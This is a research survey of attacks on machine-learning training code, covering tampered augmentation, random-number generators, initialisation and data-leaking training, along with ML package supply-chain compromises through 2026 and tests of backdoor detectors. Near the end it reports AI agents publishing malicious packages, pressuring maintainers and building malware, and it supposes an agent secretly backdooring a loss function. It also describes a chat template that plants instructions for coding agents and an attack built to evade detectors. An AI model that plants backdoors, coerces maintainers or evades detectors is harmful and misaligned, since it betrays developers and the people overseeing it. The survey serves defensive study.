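Proof-of-learning is a scheme that lets someone show that they did the work of training a model. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) considers a cheat who reorders genuine data to bring their own model's weights close to someone else's. It concludes that this is unlikely to succeed because each update is an average over the batch. Reaching one particular set of weights is harder than planting a backdoor, since many sets of weights could contain the same backdoor, but the analysis still counts against the claim that choosing the order gives an attacker arbitrary control.

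Training experiments without an attacker offer indirect evidence of how much data order matters. LeDoux cites thousands of curriculum experiments from 2021 in which ordering examples by difficulty helped only marginally on clean data, as long as training ran to convergence. If a helpful order makes so little difference on standard tasks, a subtle harmful order may also have little effect. But LeDoux argues that those experiments shuffled the data within each stage, which cancelled most of the effect of order.

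In federated learning, many devices train one model on their own data and share the updates. According to LeDoux, federated learning researchers have treated unrepresentative sequences of data mainly as an obstacle to convergence. Data selection for language models is closer to the backdoor experiments, because a program that chooses which documents a model trains on already has the control needed for batch replacement. Researchers have studied which documents to select to improve the model, which leaves open what a malicious selector could train it to do.

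### No test on a large model

As of September 2026, no published experiment appears to have planted a backdoor by order alone, with every example used once per epoch. The 2021 backdoors all relied on replacement, and there appears to be no independent replication of them or published failure to replicate them. The later experiments with order, on a digit classifier and a two-layer transformer, did not involve a trigger.

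The original procedure would also be difficult to use against large language models. The attacker collects data during the first epoch and attacks from the second, but developers often pretrain a language model on most of its text only once. An attacker inside the storage system could read the data ahead of time, but would still need a surrogate model good enough to imitate the target's gradients, and 300 gradient computations for every batch it chose.

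Fine-tuning is more convenient for the attacker, since developers often pass over a small dataset several times. But a small dataset offers fewer different batches to choose from, and fine-tuning usually uses a low learning rate, which weakens the effect of order. Replacement could still work, because repeating some examples and omitting others changes what the model learns at any learning rate.

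## Experiments with other training code: augmentation, random numbers and data leakage

Besides the loss computation and the batch sampler, researchers have altered the code that augments images, the random number generator and the procedure that sets a model's starting weights, all without changing the stored data. Some of these changes plant a backdoor, while others lower the model's accuracy, falsify a safety certificate or make the model leak its training data. An attacker can also add a backdoor after training. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, wrote backdoors directly into finished weights, and a malicious compiler can add one when it converts a model for use.

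### Why augmentation gives an attacker cover

Even when no one has tampered with the training code, augmentation makes the images that reach the model differ from the files on disk, and some common methods make large changes. CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes their labels. AugMix distorts an image in several random ways and blends the results with the original.

An attacker who writes augmentation code has less access than one who writes loss code, because augmentation code normally handles the examples but not the model. The attacker can still carry out ordinary data poisoning in memory. In *Augmentation Backdoors*, Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022) note that programmers usually write augmentation as a wrapper around the dataset, which lets the code change labels and store information between calls. The paper presents three attacks that the team built into augmentation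 code.

### Ordinary transforms as triggers

The simplest attack picks a random share of each batch, applies one transform to those images and changes their labels to class 0. The transform then serves as the trigger. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and a related network trained on CIFAR-100.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Trigger success rate | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Trigger success rate |
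|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.4% | 10.1% | 78.1% | 2.3% |
| Rotation by 45° | 94.7% | 100% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Blur | 94.4% | 100% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Inverted colours | 94.1% | 99.0% | 77.5% | 95.9% |
| Vertical flip | 92.5% | 98.7% | 75.0% | 91.9% |
| CutMix with an image from another class | 94.6% | 99.5% | 77.5% | 99.2% |

The attacker needs to know very little, because the same few lines work on any image dataset with a class 0. But several of these triggers occur by accident. An out-of-focus camera would make the backdoored sign classifier give the same answer for every sign, and a developer who tested the model on blurred photographs would find the fault without looking for an attack.

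Checking labels after augmentation could also catch most versions of the attack. Rance and colleagues expect this check to work less well against the CutMix version, because ordinary CutMix also changes labels.

The second attack leaves the labels unchanged and hides the backdoor in a generative adversarial network (GAN), a network trained to produce new images that resemble its training data. Some developers use such a generator to supply extra training examples. The attacker trains it so that, given a handwritten 1, it sometimes produces a 0 with the trigger drawn on it. The training program keeps the label "1", and the classifier learns to read a triggered 0 as a 1. The code contains nothing suspicious because the behaviour is in the generator's weights. But anyone who looked at the generated images would see zeros labelled as ones.

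This attack reduced accuracy far too much. On MNIST, its best version reached a 99.7% success rate but cut normal accuracy from 99.3% to 83.3%. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, accuracy fell from 84.1% to between 26% and 53%. The comparison model used no generator, so the results don't separate the backdoor's effect on accuracy from that of a generator of the same quality that plants no backdoor. The Omniglot success rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests a test on very few triggered images.

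### Tuning clean images to imitate a poisoned batch

The third attack adapts the gradient matching that Shumailov and colleagues used to select clean batches. Instead of searching for a batch with the right gradient, Rance and colleagues keep the batch they are given and tune how AugMix distorts it. If $A_w(X)$ is the batch $X$ after AugMix with blending weights $w$, and $\hat{X}$ is a poisoned version of the same batch, the code searches for the $w$ that minimises

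$$\left\| \nabla L(\hat{X}, \theta) - \nabla L(A_w(X), \theta) \right\|^p .$$

The blending weights are continuous, so the code can optimize them with gradient descent. Unmodified AugMix draws these weights at random. The attack produces only images that unmodified AugMix could also have produced, and it keeps their labels correct.

The experiment used CIFAR-10 and the flag trigger from the batch-selection study. After ten clean epochs, Rance and colleagues trained the model on ten attack batches, with 200 tuning steps for each.

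| Batch size | Accuracy, normal → attacked | Trigger success rate | Same trigger, batch selection (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 84.1% → 79.7% | 84.7% | 56.3% |
| 64 | 84.0% → 79.5% | 89.9% | 48.8% |
| 128 | 83.8% → 79.1% | 95.8% | 68.1% |

Some of the improvement may come from a better surrogate model. Rance and colleagues used a ResNet-50 as both target and surrogate, whereas the earlier black-box attack used a ResNet-18 as the surrogate for a VGG16. An attacker who publishes augmentation code doesn't know which architecture each user will choose, so a fair test would have to use a surrogate whose architecture differs from the target's.

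Wrong answers were much more likely to be the attacker's chosen label than in batch selection. At a batch size of 64, at most about 6% of triggered images received any other wrong label, assuming the test images divide equally among the ten classes. For batch selection the figure was at least 29%.

The result is also evidence about why gradient matching works. Unlike batch selection, the AugMix attack can't succeed by favouring batches with many images of the target class, because it augments whatever images it receives and leaves their labels unchanged. It could still distort images of the target class more heavily than the rest, which would teach the model to give that label to anything strange-looking. Rance and colleagues don't test whether this happens.

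The attack requires the augmentation code to train a surrogate model throughout the run. Rance and colleagues acknowledge that the tuning takes a noticeable amount of time and that careful reading of the source code would expose the attack.

### A distortion that reveals the label

*Flareon* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2022; journal version January 2026) describes a much smaller change that also keeps the labels correct. The code creates one random distortion for each class, a grid of numbers that shifts every pixel by at most about one pixel's width. After the ordinary augmentation, it takes 80% of the images in each batch and applies the distortion for each image's true class.

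Every stop sign therefore carries the "stop" distortion and keeps the label "stop". The distortion is an easier clue than the picture, especially when strong augmentation makes the picture harder to recognise, so the model learns to rely on the distortion. Once the model is in use, the attacker applies the "speed limit" distortion to a photograph of a stop sign, and the model classifies it as "speed limit". Every class has its own distortion, so the attacker can choose any label for any image.

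The table shows main-task accuracy without and with the attack. CelebA contains photographs of faces, which the researchers sorted into eight classes. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of the ImageNet collection.

| Data and model | Share of images distorted | Main-task accuracy | Trigger success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 80% | 96.0% → 95.8% | 94.2% |
| CIFAR-10, SENet-18 | 80% | 95.4% → 95.1% | 94.4% |
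| CIFAR-10, MobileNet V2 | 80% | 95.3% → 94.6% | 97.3% |
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 80% | 78.9% → 80.1% | 99.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 80% | 58.8% → 57.2% | 74.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 90% | 58.8% → 55.1% | 96.6% |

The attack lowers accuracy slightly on CIFAR-10 and more on Tiny-ImageNet, where the attacker has to distort more images to get a reliable backdoor. It also depends on strong augmentation. Without augmentation, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 92.3% to 78.2% and the attack's success rate was only 65.9%. An attacker who supplies the augmentation package can ensure that the augmentation is strong enough.

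Qin and colleagues say that the attack needs no prior knowledge of the victim's data, model or settings. That is nearly right for the random version, but the attacker must know the distortions to use them, and never sees them if the victim's computer generates new ones. The code would therefore have to contain fixed distortions or a fixed seed, and the attacker would need to know the image size and the order in which the victim numbers the classes.

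The problem is worse for an optional version that adjusts the distortions during training to make them fainter, because the final distortions exist only on the victim's machine. A blind attacker can't use this version without some way to retrieve them. On CIFAR-10, this version reduced the distance between the original and altered images from 1.65 to 0.67, with a success rate of 91.8%.

Unlike the altered loss code, the random version needs no extra forward or backward pass through the model, so timing the training steps would reveal little. But the attacker has to add the trigger to the image file itself, and resizing or compressing the image might weaken a shift of less than a pixel.

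### Random numbers that falsify a certificate

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that random draws can hide a backdoor in models that keep their random layer fixed. Practical experiments with tampered random number generators have had a different aim. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) altered a generator to falsify a safety certificate, leaving the model itself unchanged.

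The certificate comes from randomised smoothing, here in a version that counts the model's answers to noisy copies of an input. If the most common answer has probability $p$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the certified radius is

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution. With high confidence, no change to the input smaller than $R$ can alter the smoothed answer. This holds only if the noise really is normal. (The formula is the simplified form, in which all other answers count as the runner-up.)

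Dahiya and colleagues changed the random number generator in NumPy, a standard Python library for numerical work. The generator produces 64-bit integers, and NumPy converts each one into a normally distributed number, using one bit for the sign. In the strongest attack, the altered code fixes that bit so every number is positive. The noise can then only brighten the image, so it samples only a small part of the region around the image that the certificate is supposed to cover.

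Dahiya and colleagues certified 500 CIFAR-10 test images with a ResNet-110 and $\sigma = 0.25$. The attack inflated the certified radius by a factor of at least 1.5 for 28% of the images compared, with a maximum factor of 81, and reduced it for 24%. They cite earlier measurements on ImageNet in which the chance of finding an input that fools the model was 17% within 1.5 times the true radius and 53% within twice the true radius. An analyst who trusted the false certificates would therefore face a real risk, on a substantial minority of images, that an input within the certified radius could fool the model.

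The factor of 81 is probably less alarming than it sounds. When the two leading answers are almost tied, the radius without tampering is close to zero, so even a small increase produces a large ratio. For example, if tampering raises $p$ from 0.51 to 0.98, the radius grows about 82-fold, from 0.006 to 0.51.

### How much randomness a test has to see

NIST's standard tests for random number generators miss the attack only when they use short samples, although the paper's abstract states that they fail to detect it. Three of the tests can be run on as few as 100 bits, and at that length they don't detect the tampering. With a million bits, the same three tests detected every altered generator.

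The simplest of them counts ones and zeros. Forcing one bit in every 64 to zero lowers the share of ones from 50% to about 49.2%. In 100 bits, the expected shortfall is less than one, compared with random variation of about five. In a million bits, the expected shortfall is about 7,800, compared with random variation of about 500.

A million bits is only about 0.05% of the randomness needed to certify one image, because the experiment used 10,000 noisy copies of each image and each CIFAR-10 image holds 3,072 numbers. A quick check on a longer sample would have caught these attacks. The full NIST suite takes hours, and Dahiya and colleagues consider continuous testing impractical.

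A weaker version of the attack was harder to detect after the library had converted the bits into normally distributed numbers. One statistical test on 5,000 draws gave a p-value of 0.045, so the draws passed at the 0.01 threshold that NIST recommends.

Dahiya and colleagues want separate randomness standards for machine learning. Cryptographers mainly need unpredictable numbers, while smoothing needs numbers with the right distribution. Even if a generator's output is unpredictable, faulty code can convert it into numbers with the wrong distribution. They recommend testing the distribution an application actually uses, on about 100,000 samples when it relies on normal noise.

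### Starting weights that prevent learning

An attacker can also do harm just by rearranging a model's random starting weights. In *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning*, Grosse, Trost and colleagues (2019) kept every value in each weight matrix and changed only its position, so the average, spread and histogram of the weights stayed the same.

Suppose two layers of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, each have the four weights −0.3, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. The attacker puts the negative weights together in one row of the first layer and in one column of the second. For an input of $(1, 1)$, the layers compute

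$$\mathrm{ReLU}\begin{pmatrix} -0.3 & -0.2 \\ 0.4 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}\begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & -0.3 \\ 0.1 & -0.2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The positive weights in the second layer multiply the unit that is zero, and the negative weights multiply the unit that isn't. No signal gets through, so no gradient comes back and the layers can't learn. A model that learned nothing would arouse suspicion immediately, so Grosse and colleagues shift the columns to keep a chosen number of units active. This lets the attacker set roughly how much the model can learn.

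The attack needs neither the training data nor the training settings. In these experiments it lowered accuracy but did not plant a backdoor. Accuracy reached only about 50% on MNIST, where normal training exceeds 98%, and slightly more than 50% on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, where normal training exceeds 90%. A small network on CIFAR reached 50% instead of 65%.

An owner would notice losses this large on a familiar benchmark, but might blame the data or the architecture on a new task with no known target. Anyone who plotted a weight matrix as an image would see the rearrangement at once, because the negative values form a solid block. Even in a matrix of 16 weights, the chance that unaltered random draws would separate by sign this way is about one in 13,000.

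Changing the initialisation can also do damage that an ordinary accuracy test misses. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) compared several standard schemes for drawing starting weights and found that the resulting models had similar accuracy on normal inputs. But when the researchers made small, calculated changes to MNIST images, accuracy differed by about 60% between the best and worst schemes. The experiment did not involve an attacker, but it suggests that one could make a model easier to fool by switching from one reputable scheme to another.

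### Training code that makes a model leak data

Altered training code can also store private data in the finished model. Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017), in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, considered a supplier who writes the training code, never observes the training, and later gains access to the model. In tests on image, face and text classifiers, they found that a model could hold recoverable parts of its training data and still be about as accurate as a normal one.

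If the attacker can later read the weights, the code can hide data in their least significant bits. A weight usually takes up 32 bits, and changing the last 16 alters its value by less than 1%. In a ResNet-18, those bits could hold about 22 megabytes, or about 7,000 uncompressed CIFAR-10 images. Converting the weights to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, erases the hidden data because it discards those bits. Another method adds a term to the loss that pushes the weights to follow the pattern of the private data. This term resembles regularisation, which adds a penalty to discourage extreme weights.

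An attacker who can only submit inputs and see the answers needs a different method. The training code generates artificial inputs from a rule the attacker knows and labels them to encode the private data. The attacker later submits the same inputs and reads the data from the labels the model returns. This looks like augmentation, but its capacity is low. With ten classes, each answer carries about three bits, so one uncompressed CIFAR-10 image would take about 8,200 artificial inputs.

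A membership inference attack is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training set. This can matter even if the attacker never recovers the full record. If a clinic trained a model only on its cancer patients, for example, confirming that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* considers altered training code that makes the attack much easier for someone who knows which special inputs to submit, while ordinary privacy audits find little wrong.

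These attacks have no trigger that makes the model misbehave towards its users. Keeping the training machine offline doesn't stop them, because the data is stored in the model and can be extracted once the developer publishes the model or opens it to queries. Li, Zhou and colleagues exploit the same weakness to steal secrets during local fine-tuning, using code that comes with a downloaded model.

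### What a reviewer would see

| Code altered | Change needed | Result | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss computation | A second task and a way to balance it | Backdoor | Triggered copies and false labels in memory; slower steps in the full version |
| Batch selection | A gradient search over candidate batches | Backdoor, with large triggers | Some examples repeat and others never appear |
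| Simple augmentation | A few lines | Backdoor | A line that overwrites labels |
| Image generator | New weights, no suspicious code | Backdoor, with a large loss of accuracy | Generated images that don't match their labels |
| AugMix | A surrogate model and a tuning loop | Backdoor | Model training inside augmentation code |
| Distortion by class | A few lines | Backdoor | Augmentation that depends on the label |
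| Random number generator | A few lines in a numerical library | False certificate | Nothing in the training code; a bias in long samples |
| Starting weights | A routine that sorts the weights | Low accuracy | Blocks of negative weights |
| Data storage in the model | Code that edits weights, adds a loss term or creates inputs | Leak of private data | Unexplained edits, penalties or artificial examples |

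The amount of code in an attack is a poor guide to its harm. The AugMix attack needs a second model and lowers accuracy by more than four points, while Qin and colleagues' distortion takes a few lines and lowers it by less than one point on CIFAR-10. A reviewer could easily miss those lines because they use a standard image-warping function and don't change any labels. The suspicious detail is that the routine uses each image's class, which it shouldn't need just to warp images.

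## Observed compromises of machine learning software and the state of its testing

An attack through training code requires the attacker to get altered code onto a developer's machine. Attackers have done this repeatedly since 2022 by compromising the software supply chain, which is the outside packages, build tools and distribution services a program depends on. In the best-documented cases, they stole passwords and keys or mined cryptocurrency. It is harder to find out whether anyone has used such access to change what a model learns, because such an attack would leave few of the signs that exposed the others.

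### A package with a familiar name

Most Python developers install packages with the program pip, which normally downloads them from the Python Package Index (PyPI), where anyone can publish. In December 2022, PyTorch's "nightly" builds, which contain newer changes than its stable releases, depended on a package called torchtriton that PyTorch distributed from its own server. An attacker uploaded a different package to PyPI under the same name. Because pip gave PyPI precedence over PyTorch's server, it installed the attacker's version.

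PyTorch warned everyone who had used pip to install a nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December to remove it. The fake package contained a program that sent the attacker system details, SSH keys (which give access to other machines) and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. Stable releases were unaffected. The program ran only when other code imported the package, which PyTorch did not do by default, so some people who installed the package never ran the program. PyTorch's notice doesn't give the number of people who installed the package or ran the program.

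The attacker needed no access to PyTorch's accounts or source code. A reviewer could have read every line of PyTorch and found nothing wrong.

### Malicious code in a model class

Ultralytics is a popular package for training and running YOLO models, which find objects in images. Between 4 and 7 December 2024, an attacker got malicious code into four of its releases. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) traces the first two to the project's automated build on GitHub. The attacker tampered with stored files that the build reused, and the project's own publishing process then distributed the infected releases. In TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack*, the company's founder, Glenn Jocher, also says the code was injected in the deployment process.

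The developers published clean versions, but the attacker then used an old, unrevoked access token to upload two more malicious releases directly to PyPI.

Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, found that the first two malicious releases of the Ultralytics package downloaded a program that mines cryptocurrency. The third sent out the machine's environment variables, which often include passwords, and the fourth mined cryptocurrency again. The malicious releases were available for more than 12 hours. Google Colab, a service for running Python code on Google's computers, banned some users because the mining looked like abuse.

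In the first two releases, the attacker put the code that started the miner in the file that defines the YOLO model. The code ran whenever a program created a model. Because it ran in the same process as the model, it could have changed how the model trained, but it only started the miner.

Schulz and colleagues also recovered the data that the third release sent out. The attacker used a free service that kept only the first 100 requests from each operating system, and Linux machines reached that limit in 43 seconds. The researchers attribute those requests to 50 machines, of which 44 were running GitHub's automated build service, four were on Amazon's SageMaker and two were on Colab with graphics processors. Developers use SageMaker and Colab to train models, so the attacker probably reached some training machines. But most of the victims in that first minute were automated builds, which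 are likely to fetch a new release sooner than people do.

### Compromises in 2026

LiteLLM lets programs call models from many AI providers through a single interface. In March 2026, attackers published malicious releases of it using a token exposed by a compromise of Trivy, a security scanner. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the malware collects publishing tokens from the machines of developers who install it, and the attackers use those tokens to compromise more packages.

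According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, on 22 April attackers took over the account of a maintainer of Xinference, a package for running models, and added code that stole credentials. The handbook describes the next case, PyTorch Lightning, as the third major compromise of AI packages in six weeks.

PyTorch Lightning matters most for training because it supplies the training loop. The company behind it, Lightning AI, published an advisory on 30 April, reproduced in OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026). The advisory states that two releases contained code that appeared to harvest credentials, and tells users to delete them and rebuild any affected system. On 12 May, the company was still investigating how the attackers had got in. Safety's *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise* states that the main Lightning package is usually downloaded more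 than 11 million times a month. It describes the attack as two files of malicious code, a 19-line launcher and a short packaging instruction.

Attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that they used stolen GitHub tokens both to submit and to approve malicious packages. According to an analysis by the Japanese security company GMO Flatt Security, summarised in ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体*, the added code stole credentials and checked every hour for new instructions, which let the attackers run any code on an infected machine. They could have used this to alter a training program later without publishing another package.

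On 17 November, an attacker published two malicious releases of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents. According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026), the code stole stored credentials and tried to obtain new ones from cloud services. The releases depended on the genuine core of the framework, which kept working normally. The attacker uploaded the second release after PyPI had blocked the first.

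### How close the code came to training

How much an attacker could do to a model depends partly on when the added code runs.

| Compromise | When the code ran | Access to training |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | During installation | The machine and its files |
| PyTorch nightly | When a program imported the fake package | The process that imported it |
| Ultralytics, first two releases | When a program created a model | The process holding the model |
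| PyTorch Lightning | When a program imported the library | The process running the training loop |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Whenever Python started | Every Python program in that environment |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Whenever Python started | Every Python program in that environment |

Python code can replace functions that belong to other packages, so a package unrelated to training can alter the loss computation if it runs in the same process. A developer who reviews only PyTorch and the training library would miss this, because the altered function in memory would no longer match the file on disk.

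The attackers in the Ultralytics and Lightning cases came closest to the position that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov assumed for their blind attacker. However, the blind attacker knows the main task, while the attackers in these cases published code to a large and varied group of users they didn't know. To plant a particular backdoor, an attacker in that position would still need to guess which users were training a suitable model, or write code that identified the task automatically.

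### How many people installed the releases

The malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026 were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes, and PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of them. At the usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, all versions of LiteLLM together would have been installed about 258,000 times in that period. PyPI concludes that between 40% and 50% of installations fetched the newest version, while the rest specified an older one. The downloads probably reached far fewer than 119,000 machines, since automated builds often install the same package many times.

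PyPI blocked the two Agent Framework releases after about 31 and 8 minutes. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* estimates that people downloaded them around 150 times, based on an average of 287 downloads an hour. That rate gives about 190 downloads over the combined 39 minutes. If only 46% of installations fetched the newest version, as with LiteLLM, the figure would be under 90.

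These times are much shorter than the five days of the PyTorch case, but they may not be a good guide to how long an altered loss would go undetected. PyPI received 13 reports from users during the LiteLLM attack, the first of them 79 minutes after the upload. Those users were reacting to a program that searched for passwords and sent them to an outside server, which an altered loss does not need to do.

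### Has anyone used this access to change a model?

Investigators did not report a change to a loss function, a data sampler or a model's weights in any of these package compromises. Schulz and colleagues checked claims that Ultralytics models on Hugging Face were malicious and concluded that the claims were false alarms. The attacker had edited the Python code around the model but not the model itself.

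In 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, accused an intern of sabotaging the training of its models. The company accused the intern of disrupting the training, not of planting a hidden trigger.

Attackers have also altered downloadable models without changing what the weights compute. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the security firm malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, which users had downloaded 2,428 times. Two contained a Windows program, appended after the weights, that gives an attacker remote control. In the other three, the chat template, a short script that prepares each prompt for the model, added instructions whenever a user typed "What is". An AI coding agent that followed the instructions would download and run a malicious program.

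To a user, those three models resemble backdoored ones because they behave differently when a chosen trigger phrase appears. But the behaviour comes from a readable script stored beside the weights and can be removed by deleting that script, whereas a backdoor learned through training has no separate file to delete. Finding five malicious models among 3.27 million also doesn't show how many models contain learned backdoors, because searching for hidden programs and instructions doesn't reveal how weights respond to an unknown trigger.

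The lack of reports is weak evidence that no one has tried. Suppose attackers had planted ten backdoors through public packages, and investigators had a 5% chance of finding and reporting each one. The chance that they would report none would be $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. If the chance of finding and reporting each one were 90%, it would be one in ten billion. No one has measured the real detection rate, but it is probably low because a backdoored model stays accurate on ordinary tests, its owner sees no stolen money or blocked account, and a wrong answer on a triggered input looks like an ordinary mistake.

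A better reason to think that such attacks are rare is that the attacker has to wait for any benefit. Stolen credentials and mined cryptocurrency are useful within minutes, whoever the victim is. A backdoor becomes useful only after the victim finishes training and deploys the model somewhere the attacker can reach, and a blind attacker may never learn that this has happened. Most criminals would choose the quicker reward. This argument is weaker for an attacker with a specific target and plenty of time, such as a government that knows which library a rival uses.

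### What the tests checked

A change to a library's loss code has to get past the library's automated tests and reviewers. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov examined the tests in the three most popular PyTorch repositories on GitHub at the time (fairseq, transformers and fast.ai). The tests checked the shape of the loss, such as whether it was a single number, but not its value.

They also wrote a change to the transformers library that added their attack to the code of a RoBERTa text classifier. It passed all of the library's unit tests, which are automated checks of individual parts of a program. The researchers made the change in their own copy of the library, so the result is not evidence that the maintainers would have accepted it. Anyone who read the change could have seen the second forward pass, the invented labels and the routine for balancing two losses.

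Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov considered manual review the only defence open-source training frameworks then had against malicious code. They added that these frameworks had thousands of separate copies, many of them private, and that it was unclear how anyone reviewed those copies. This describes the libraries as of 2021, and their tests may have improved since.

They say the checks are missing partly because results on graphics processors vary with the hardware and with randomness in the operating system, which makes exact values hard to test. This makes a full training run difficult to test, but a single loss is easier because the test can use a small model on an ordinary processor with a fixed seed. The remaining rounding differences are normally tiny.

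To catch the altered code, however, a test would have to independently calculate the correct loss from the model's outputs and require a nearly exact match. Unit tests often use small untrained models to save time. An untrained classifier with three classes gives each a probability of about a third, so its loss is about 1.10 whatever the label. The backdoor task's loss is then also about 1.10, and so is any weighted average of the two. A test that accepted anything within 10% of the expected loss would therefore probably pass the altered code.

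Even an exact test can miss an attack that is inactive while the test runs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's code could delay its attack until training had almost converged, so a test that computes the loss a few times on a new model would not detect it.

### Code that skipped the repository

In most of these compromises, the malicious code never passed through the source repository, so better tests there would not have stopped it. PyPI found no matching activity in the Ultralytics repository for the second pair of malicious releases. GMO Flatt Security found three files in the October LiteLLM package that were missing from the version on GitHub. Safety's evidence on Lightning suggests that someone used valid publishing credentials outside the normal release process.

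A library can have careful reviewers and thorough tests while its users install code that was never reviewed or tested. The tests protect those users only if someone runs them on the published package.

An attacker who adds code to a published package without changing its public repository leaves a difference between the two, so anyone who compares them can find the added code. The next genuine release also removes the code for users who upgrade. An attacker who wanted an altered loss function to remain in a library for years would probably have to get it into the source, where every contributor could read it.

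PyPI cites an attack outside machine learning on xz-utils, a widely used set of compression tools, in which an attacker hid malicious code inside a binary archive that reviewers couldn't easily read. Attackers could hide code in a similar way in a training library, since developers often need to store small models or sample data for their tests. An altered loss function written in ordinary Python would be easier to find if someone reviewed the code.

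### AI systems that write the code

Reviewers increasingly have to judge code that no person wrote. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its main codebase in May 2026. This is Anthropic's own figure for all merged code, so the share for training code could be higher or lower. It is not evidence that any of the code was harmful.

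If AI systems produce code faster than people did, reviewers will have less time for each line unless the number of reviewers also grows. This matters for attacks on training code, because several need only a few lines, and some of those lines look ordinary.

A coding agent may also have more access than a blind attacker who contributes to a public library. An agent inside a company may write the loss function, start the training run and read the results. If an attacker gained control of such an agent, or the agent itself pursued a harmful aim, the attack would no longer be blind, because the agent could test whether the backdoor worked and adjust the balance between the main task and the backdoor task. This would remove the main difficulty Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had to solve.

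AI agents have already taken part in attacks on the software supply chain. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that an Anthropic model had published a malicious package on PyPI during a cybersecurity test. In August, Business Standard reported that an AI agent had pressed an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code. The second case is more relevant to training libraries, because they have relied largely on maintainers' judgement to keep out bad changes to the loss. An agent can keep up that pressure on many maintainers at once, at little cost.

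A third case involved a fake Llama model, which an account published on Hugging Face on 24 November. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes research into the account by JFrog, a software security company. The files contained credential-stealing code and no real weights. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the uploader's own machine and published the agent's keys. JFrog learned from this that an AI agent was responsible. JFrog's title refers to the agent's "operator", so a person was probably directing it.

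Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved on the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. The malicious code ran when a user loaded the model and allowed it to execute its own Python files. Many popular models require the same permission, so users are used to granting it.

A mistake exposed the agent, much as cryptocurrency mining exposed the Ultralytics attacker. The agent's code had to send stolen data somewhere, and that traffic could be traced. An agent that altered a loss function would produce no such traffic because it would have no data to send.

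## Tests of defences: checking the code, the model and the training run

Most backdoor defences are meant for someone who receives a model or training data from a stranger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that a developer who trains her own model on trusted data has no reason to use them, but they still tested three of these defences against their altered loss function. Other researchers have proposed checking the code before it runs, or checking afterwards that a training run went as claimed.

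### Searching the finished model for a trigger

Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes a model give the same label to any image. A large enough patch can fool any image classifier, so only an unusually small one suggests a backdoor. SentiNet finds the part of an image that most influenced the model's answer, cuts it out and pastes it onto other images. If those images all then get the same label, that part is probably a trigger.

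Neural Cleanse and SentiNet's method can both expose a backdoor if the attacker takes no precautions against detection. In an ImageNet model trained with the basic attack, Neural Cleanse clearly identified the 9-pixel trigger, and SentiNet's method showed the model focusing on it.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov then added an evasion term to the loss. To evade Neural Cleanse, the attack code runs the detector's search during training and teaches the model to classify images correctly despite the patches the search finds. The detector then finds no patch smaller than it would in a clean model. To evade SentiNet, the term penalises the model for focusing on different regions of an image when the trigger is present. The table also includes gradient shaping, a defence that acts during training, which the attack evaded without an extra term.

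| Defence | Main-task accuracy | Change | Trigger success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 68.20% | −0.9 points | 99.94% |
| SentiNet | 68.76% | −0.3 points | 99.97% |
| Gradient shaping | 66.01% | none | 99.15% |

"Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models" concludes that a blind attack can evade any known defence. This claim is broader than the tests support, since they covered only three of 18 defences, one from each of three groups, and used a single pixel pattern on a single architecture. The attacker must choose which detectors to evade before releasing the code, so a developer who keeps old models and scans them with newer detectors has an advantage.

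Some detectors need examples of triggered inputs to learn from, but the altered loss leaves none in the stored data. Other detectors compare the suspect model with reference models trained on clean data, but the reference models will also have the backdoor if the developer trains them with the same compromised library.

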